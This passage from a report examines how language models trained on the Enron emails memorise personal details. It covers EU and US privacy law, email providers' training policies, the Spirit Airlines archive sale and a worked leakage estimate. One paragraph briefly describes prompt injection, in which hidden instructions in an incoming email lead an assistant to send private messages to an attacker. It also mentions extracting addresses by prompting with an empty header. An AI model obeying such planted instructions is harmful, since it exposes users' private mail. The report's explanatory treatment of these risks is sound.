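| The 2003 release | The Commission | The public | To show the evidence from an investigation into energy prices |
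| The research copy | Carnegie Mellon | Mostly researchers | To study email, with a request to respect the people in it |
| A model's answer | Whoever runs the model | Any user | Whatever the user wants |

The public's interest in the evidence about energy prices may justify what the second row describes, but not what the fourth describes, because nobody needs Mira's operation or phone number to judge how Enron traded electricity. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the release therefore does not settle whether training a model on the emails is acceptable.

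Nissenbaum allows new uses to break old norms if they serve people better, and a developer could argue that models which write useful emails are an example. According to MIT Technology Review, no other public collection of real office email compares with this one. Researchers had also worked with the corpus for more than fifteen years before the Pile, long enough to develop their own norms. But those norms mostly concerned studying how people write, not repeating private messages to unrelated users. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the answer also depends on the detail repeated, because a work number in a signature is much less sensitive than news of an operation.

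In the 2022 paper *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues argued that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for the public. That would exclude the Enron emails, however long they had been online.

### Details without a source or date

A reader who finds Mira's number in the corpus can see that it comes from a 2001 Enron email, but a model can give the number with no sign of its age or origin. The Pile's builders made this more likely by removing the message headers, which normally include the date. If the phone company has since given 555-0142 to someone else, anyone who calls it will reach a stranger.

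A model can also output Mira's number to someone who was not looking for it and has never heard of the corpus. The argument that a search is faster does not cover this case. Such a disclosure is probably rare for any one person, but it does not require a determined attacker.

Deleting an email from the corpus does not remove it from a model that has already trained on it. The Pile's copy should reflect Carnegie Mellon's deletions up to 2015, but may not include those that Nuix and EDRM made in their separate edition. Old copies of the corpus also keep emails that were later deleted, but their owners can find and delete them. Removing an email from a trained model requires the methods in the previous section, none of which is fully reliable.

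### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information that has already been published. The regulation covers both training a model on such information and producing an output that reveals it. It is disputed whether the model's parameters also count as personal data. If they do, an organisation may need a legal basis just to keep a copy of the model.

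Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not store personal data. It gives the example of an invented name, "Mia Müller". A model stores fragments such as "Mü" and "ller", and numbers that reflect how fragments tend to follow one another, rather than an entry for the name. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person. The authority argues that neither the fragments nor the numbers do this. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

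Under the court's rulings, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The Hamburg authority also argued that extraction takes expertise and money, may involve illegally breaking a developer's safeguards, and requires the training data to check the results. Developers rarely publish that data in full.

This second argument fits the Enron case badly. The emails are public, and anyone can download GPT-J and run it without safeguards. Prompting with an empty email header is enough to extract real addresses. The authority describes extraction as observed in fine-tuned models, but GPT-J and Pythia leak without fine-tuning. It also states that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model. Ruzzetti and colleagues later adjusted particular parameters in GPT-J with little effect on its other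 output.

The first argument is harder to test, because the Hamburg authority says it does not depend on how easily someone can extract the data. It is plausible for common names and phrases, but much less so for a phone number that a model gives for one person and could not have worked out from general patterns. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argues that the prompt provides the missing link to a person, so the answer depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. The Hamburg authority accepts similar reasoning for library cards, whose numbers are personal data for anyone with access to the library's database.

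Other German regulators were not convinced. In October 2024 the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg said that a person may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if those parameters look nothing like the original text.

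Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data helped train it: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through a prompt, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

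GPT-J would probably fail this test. The test applies to each person, so a low average rate of leakage is not enough to pass. The most repeated addresses are far more likely to leak than the average address. Some of these are probably shared or automatic addresses, which may not relate to a person, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

The dispute about guessing also matters less under the Board's wording, which covers personal data that a model infers statistically, including inaccurate data. If a model correctly guesses Mira's address from her name, Luo and colleagues would not count the answer as memorisation, but it is still information about her.

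The Board left decisions about particular models to national regulators. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the campaign group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that this discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. Regulators in Hamburg and Dublin could therefore give a developer different answers, at least until a court decides the question.

In July 2026 the Board published draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to a ruling by the EU's highest court. The approach could help a company that holds coded records and cannot get the key. It would help much less with the Enron emails, which are harder to anonymise because they are public. Anyone can compare a coded message with the original and restore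 the names.

### What this means for a request to erase

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, for example if the organisation used the data unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including some for research and freedom of expression. The two positions lead to different results for a request like Mira's.

| Question | Hamburg authority | European Data Protection Board |
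|---|---|---|
| Can the model contain personal data? | No | Yes, unless the risk of obtaining it is insignificant |
| Does the GDPR cover a stored copy of the model? | No | Yes, if the model is not anonymous |
| What could an erasure request cover? | Inputs and outputs | Also the model, if it is not anonymous |
| Can unlawful training affect later use of the model? | No | Yes, unless the developer has made the model anonymous |

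The Board's Opinion does not set out an erasure procedure, so the entry about requests is an inference from the Board's view of what a model can contain.

On the Hamburg view, a company that offers a chatbot could answer Mira's request by filtering her number out of the replies. The Board thinks regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so a filter might not be enough, and the company might have to edit or retrain the model.

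Under either position, Mira has no practical way to reach every copy of GPT-J. Each organisation that runs the model has its own duties, and a private person who uses it only at home is generally exempt from the GDPR. The regulation covers EU-based organisations wherever the people in their data live, so a company in Dublin could owe duties to a former employee in Houston. An American research group with no European office or users might owe her none.

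The Board also expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, including where the data came from. This check is unusually easy for models trained on the Pile, because the datasheet names the Enron emails and records that nobody notified the people in them.

### When public data still needs a legal basis

A developer in the EU needs a legal basis for training on personal data, even if the data is online. Private companies often rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, a company must have a lawful and clearly stated aim that it could not achieve less intrusively, and people's rights must not outweigh that aim. When weighing those rights, the European Data Protection Board considers whether people could reasonably expect the use. Public availability is only one factor in this. Others include where the data came from, the person's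 relationship with the developer, and whether the person knows that the data is online.

Most of these factors count against training on the Enron emails. The writers had no relationship with EleutherAI, and many of those outside Enron probably do not know that their messages are public. The developer's best argument is that a model needs some real email to learn how people write it. But the emails are a tiny part of the Pile, and a developer could use invented emails or remove the contact details first.

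The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive details, such as those about health. It allows their use when the person concerned has "manifestly made" them public, but a regulator published the Enron emails. The 2014 *Google Spain* ruling supports the same distinction between a person's details and their later uses. The EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name, even when the original page lawfully stays online. The argument that a search finds the details faster is therefore weaker in Europe, where people can sometimes limit the search too.

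The Board applied these rules to AI training in draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers companies that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped, which is close to what a company does when it trains on the Pile. The Board recommends filtering out unnecessary personal data, recording the date of the data and limiting memorisation. A developer may not have to inform each person if this would take disproportionate effort, as it probably would for everyone who wrote to Enron. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a strict position on unpublished messages in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), and the next section covers the further issues these messages raise.

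### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new Article 88bis would state that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that developers would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and that people could object to the use of their data.

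The campaign group noyb reads the article very differently. In *AI* (2026) it argues that the article would in effect presume that a company's interest prevails, even for decades-old data about people who were never its customers. The Enron correspondents fit that description closely. The two readings differ on whether regulators could still find that a person's rights outweigh the developer's interest, and much would depend on the final wording.

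The member states would allow only incidental traces of sensitive data in training data. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. In some cases, a filter would therefore be a legal substitute for deletion, which is close to the Hamburg authority's practical advice.

The proposal would not settle whether a model contains personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states kept the existing one. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

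### The contrast with US law

American law gives more weight to whether information is already public, especially when it comes from official records. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from public court records. The Court has also recognised that information can be more or less public. In a 1989 case about criminal records, it found a privacy interest in a compiled file, even though much of the information was already public in scattered places. That ruling concerned what the government must disclose, so it does not give people a general right against companies that train models.

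Much of US privacy law comes from individual states. In 2024, California amended its Consumer Privacy Act to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This puts California closer to the European Data Protection Board than to Hamburg on whether models can contain personal information. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), which covered the Hamburg paper that August, warned of a split between the US and EU. The amendment complicates that picture, because the two sides now disagree more about public data than about whether models can contain personal information.

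The Californian law excludes information that a government has lawfully made available from its records. A developer could argue that this covers the Enron emails, because a federal agency published them. The argument would be weaker for documents that the agency later withdrew. The law also gives people a right to deletion only for information that a business collected from them, and it generally does not bind non-profit groups. A former Enron employee in California would therefore probably struggle to have a number removed from a model trained on the Pile, even though under state law a model can contain personal information.

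## What does the Enron case imply for training on private mailboxes?

Private mailboxes share the features that made the Enron emails easy to memorise, such as replies that quote earlier messages and signatures that appear in every email. A leak from a private mailbox would usually do more harm, because the messages are not already public. Google says it does not train its general models on Gmail users' inboxes. But in November 2026 a US judge approved Google's purchase of the internal company emails of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier, for training AI.

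### What other mailboxes have in common with Enron's

Much of the repetition in the Enron corpus comes from ordinary email habits that people still have, such as replying above the earlier message, copying in colleagues and ending with a phone number. People also still mention a diagnosis or a password in messages about something else. Much of any mailbox was written by other people, who made no agreement with the account holder's email service or employer.

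Some kinds of duplication may be less common today. Gmail, for example, keeps one copy of a message and applies labels to it, so it doesn't create the folder copies found in the Enron corpus. But a company's own archive normally includes attachments, which Carnegie Mellon's release leaves out, and these may include contracts and payslips.

A much bigger difference is that the Enron emails are public, so researchers can check what a model reproduces against them. With a private mailbox, a stranger who gets a phone number out of a model has nothing to check it against, which makes the number less useful. The person whose number it is also cannot easily find out whether the model trained on her emails. If the model does repeat one of them, nobody can defend this by saying the message was already online.

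### What the email services say

Google does not train its main AI models, including Gemini, on personal emails, according to Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026). On its help page, *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google makes a narrower promise not to use data from Workspace, its email and office programs, to train models for systems outside Workspace "without permission". To improve autocomplete and spam filters, it may still use anonymised or combined records of how people respond to features such as spelling suggestions.

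In 2025, Microsoft stated in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, that it did not train its general models on customers' emails or their requests to the assistant. Meta stated the same year that it did not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI, so one participant can make the others' messages available for training.

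In November 2025 a claim spread that Google had begun to train Gemini on Gmail. The security company Malwarebytes had reported it but withdrew the claim, saying it had misunderstood a change in the wording of Gmail's settings, according to Windows Central's *Is Gemini AI reading your Gmail inbox?*. Google also denied the claim. Outsiders have to take Google's denial largely on trust because, although Google writes that independent auditors check its privacy practices, nobody outside the company can look through Gemini's training data.

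### When an assistant reads a mailbox

An assistant can use a mailbox without being trained on it. Suppose Theo asks his assistant for the phone number of his colleague Mira Oakes. A program searches his mail and puts the relevant message into the model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so once the program discards the prompt, another user cannot extract Mira's number from the model.

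Letting an assistant read a mailbox also has risks, because an incoming email might contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to send private messages to an attacker. Such a leak comes from one mailbox during one task, whereas anyone who uses a model can try to extract what it has memorised.

The distinction no longer holds if the company later trains on the conversation. Google trains on material such as prompts and Gemini's answers after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data, according to its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. In its example, a user asks for the licence plate of the family minivan, and Google wants the model to learn how to find a plate number on request without learning the number itself.

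Google's terms seem to allow training on more than Gemini's answers. According to a Google help page quoted by PC Gamer, Gemini may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from a person's emails. An unofficial copy of that page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, adds that Google trains its models on these summaries, excerpts and inferences if the user has left the "Keep Activity" setting on. The copy may be inaccurate or out of date, but Google's official Workspace page also warns that mail shared with the Gemini app from a personal account may be used for training.

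If the filter missed Mira's number, a single question from Theo would put it into the training data only a few times. The evidence on repetition suggests that a model would be unlikely to memorise it. But Mira cannot opt out, because Theo controls the setting.

### Company archives for sale

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid, as reported in Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The sale agreement listed 100 million emails in 80,000 accounts and 500 million workplace chat messages, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*.

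The number of emails is uncertain. *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a November court filing that gives a figure of about 1.9 billion, but *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) still gave 100 million after the ruling. Even the lower figure is almost 200 times the size of Carnegie Mellon's Enron release.

A contractor must remove identifying details from the emails before Google receives them, but the August agreement also required "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person stay linked. If Mira had worked at Spirit, she might become "Person 4127" in her emails, support tickets and payroll records. The Next Web points out that these links make the archive valuable for training AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, but also make the anonymity fragile. Anyone who recognised Mira in one email could find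 her other records too.

The original terms let Google choose the contractor and comment on its work. *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) objects that the agreement mentioned consumers' privacy but not employees'. The flight attendants' union made the same complaint to the court (Hong, 2026, *'Adding insult to injury'*). Google replied that it would receive no personal information. In October, 121 members of Congress warned that removing names and addresses does not necessarily make data anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

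Google then agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. An independent reviewer, chosen together with the union, must examine the contractor's assessment of how easily someone could identify the people in the processed data. Google must also keep the data confidential and may not try to identify anyone, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The union withdrew its objection on those terms, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

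If the contractor does its work well, a model trained on the archive should have few real phone numbers or addresses to memorise, and most of the Enron experiments tested for memorisation of such details. The terms offer less protection for a message that describes someone's illness or a quarrel with a manager. Such things appear in ordinary email as well as in medical and disciplinary files, and a program that looks for names and numbers will miss much of this material. People who wrote to Spirit from outside also had no union to negotiate for them.

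Smaller sales have become common. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, offers their emails, chats and documents to AI developers after removing personal details, according to its page *Turn your startup assets into capital*. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) says SimpleClosure's marketplace had handled more than 150 deals by October 2026, some for computer code. It also reports that one founder expected about $15,000 for his company's workplace records. SpaceX has discussed buying records from failed startups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, argues that European law would limit such sales because a company cannot sell data it never had a right to sell. Meta tried collecting similar material from its current employees but paused the programme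 after they protested, The Next Web reports.

Buyers sometimes train a model to do tasks that involve reading emails, rather than to predict the emails' text. Surge AI, which supplies training data, builds simulated workplaces in which agents practise such tasks. During training, the agent reads emails in its prompt and is rewarded for doing the task well. None of the experiments in earlier sections measured how much a model memorises this way.

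### One person's permission and other people's messages

A mailbox's owner can agree to let a company train on it, but cannot consent for the people who wrote to them. European and US law treat this problem differently.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications separately from the GDPR. It has covered webmail since December 2020. It generally forbids anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing a communication without the consent of "the users concerned". Both the sender and the recipient are users, so Theo's consent alone would probably not allow his email service to train on what Mira wrote. Lawyers disagree about how far the directive protects a message once it has arrived in a mailbox. The GDPR applies either way, so the service needs a legal basis for using Mira's data as well as Theo's.

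US federal law usually requires consent from only one party to an email. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, a company may intercept a message if one party agrees, unless it does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The act also restricts public email services from disclosing stored messages, but they may do so with one party's consent. This restriction generally doesn't apply to an employer that provides email only to its own staff. Employees may have little other protection in a bankruptcy. In Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, lawyers at Patterson Belknap argue that the Spirit sale exposed gaps in the US Bankruptcy Code's privacy rules, particularly for employees' information.

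California has a stricter rule. A 1967 state law prohibits secretly recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved, and two Google users relied on it in *Thele v. Google* (Insurance Journal, 2025). They alleged that Google had turned on Gemini by default in Gmail and other services, which let it track their private communications.

A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because the users had not shown that Gemini had harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did with their messages, not just what it could have done. The judge allowed the users to amend their complaint (MLex, *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge*, 2026), so her ruling leaves open whether one account holder's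 consent is enough under the Californian law.

The same reasoning would make it hard for Mira to sue over training. She would need evidence that a developer had used her email, but she cannot see the training data. She would have a stronger case if the company had announced the training in its terms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes one such case, *Khan v. Figma*, which alleges that a design software company changed its terms and opted its customers into AI training on their content.

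### An estimate for 1,000 mailboxes

Suppose an invented company has 1,000 mailboxes of 1,250 emails each, which is the average for Spirit's accounts if the archive holds 100 million emails. The Enron employees averaged about 3,400. At the invented company, each employee has sent 300 emails, each to two colleagues, so a mailbox holds 300 sent emails and 600 from colleagues. The other 350 came from outside the company.

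If each outside email went to one employee, the company's 1.25 million files contain only 650,000 different messages, 300,000 written by employees and 350,000 by outsiders. Even if every employee agreed to the training, the outsiders who wrote more than half the messages would not have been asked.

Mira works at this company, and three of her details are in its mail:

- Her signature, with the number 555-0142, is in her 300 emails. Each email is in three mailboxes, which makes 900 files. A third of the emails get a reply that quotes them in full, and each reply is also in three mailboxes, which adds 300 occurrences.
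- The personnel department emails Mira a letter about her new salary, which leaves a copy in two mailboxes. She forwards it to her manager (two more copies), who forwards it to two people in payroll (three more).
- She writes to a friend outside the company about an illness. The friend does not answer, so the only copy is in her sent folder.

| Detail | One training pass | Five passes | One pass after deduplication |
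|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number in the signature | 1,200 | 6,000 | 400 |
| Salary in the forwarded letter | 7 | 35 | 1 to 3 |
| Private note | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Deduplication leaves the phone number in 400 different messages. It may leave one to three copies of the salary letter, depending on how much Mira and her manager wrote above it.

Going by the evidence on repetition, Mira's phone number is by far the most exposed of the three details. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, Enron phone numbers that occurred dozens of times came out far more often than those that occurred only a few times. Mira's number is also the least sensitive of the three, since she gives it to everyone she writes to. Outsiders can be exposed in the same way, because a supplier who wrote to the company 60 times would have a signature in at least 60 files.

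The salary letter may be more exposed than seven copies suggest. The personnel department probably sends every employee the same letter with a different name and figure. If all 1,000 letters are forwarded as Mira's was, the standard wording occurs 7,000 times, and the model will probably memorise it. The wording does not reveal Mira's salary, but any colleague can make an accurate prompt by copying the opening of their own letter and putting Mira's name in it. A stranger would rarely have that wording. The model might then invent a plausible figure, which the colleague would have trouble telling from the real one.

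The model is least likely to reproduce the note about her illness, especially if the company's emails are a small part of a large training set. The risk is higher if the company trains a model only on its own emails and repeats them several times, as Carlini and colleagues did with individual employees' sent mail.

### Why the rates from the Pile models do not carry over

The largest Pythia model's near-verbatim rate of 7.80 per cent is not a reliable basis for predicting how many emails would leak from the invented company's 1.25 million files. Applying it would give 97,500, but Cooper and colleagues tested short excerpts from unique emails, whereas the company's files include copies and one-line replies.

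A new model is also likely to be much larger than Pythia, which would probably raise the memorisation rate. Training on the emails last, or several times, would probably raise it too. Training on them only once, early on, or removing names and numbers first, would reduce the leakage of personal details.

The risk also depends on how people access the model. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter the answers and limit the number of attempts to extract emails, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies of Pythia.

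A company that trains a model on its own mail can measure leakage directly, because it has both the emails and the model. It could hold back a random tenth of its email threads as a negative control, then run the same extraction test on those and on the threads used in training. It would have to hold back whole threads, since a reply in the training data might quote a held-back message.

The company could also add invented signatures with random phone numbers to the training emails, some once, some 7 times and some 1,200 times. This would show how many times a number must appear before the model reproduces it. Because the numbers are random, the model would very rarely produce one by chance.
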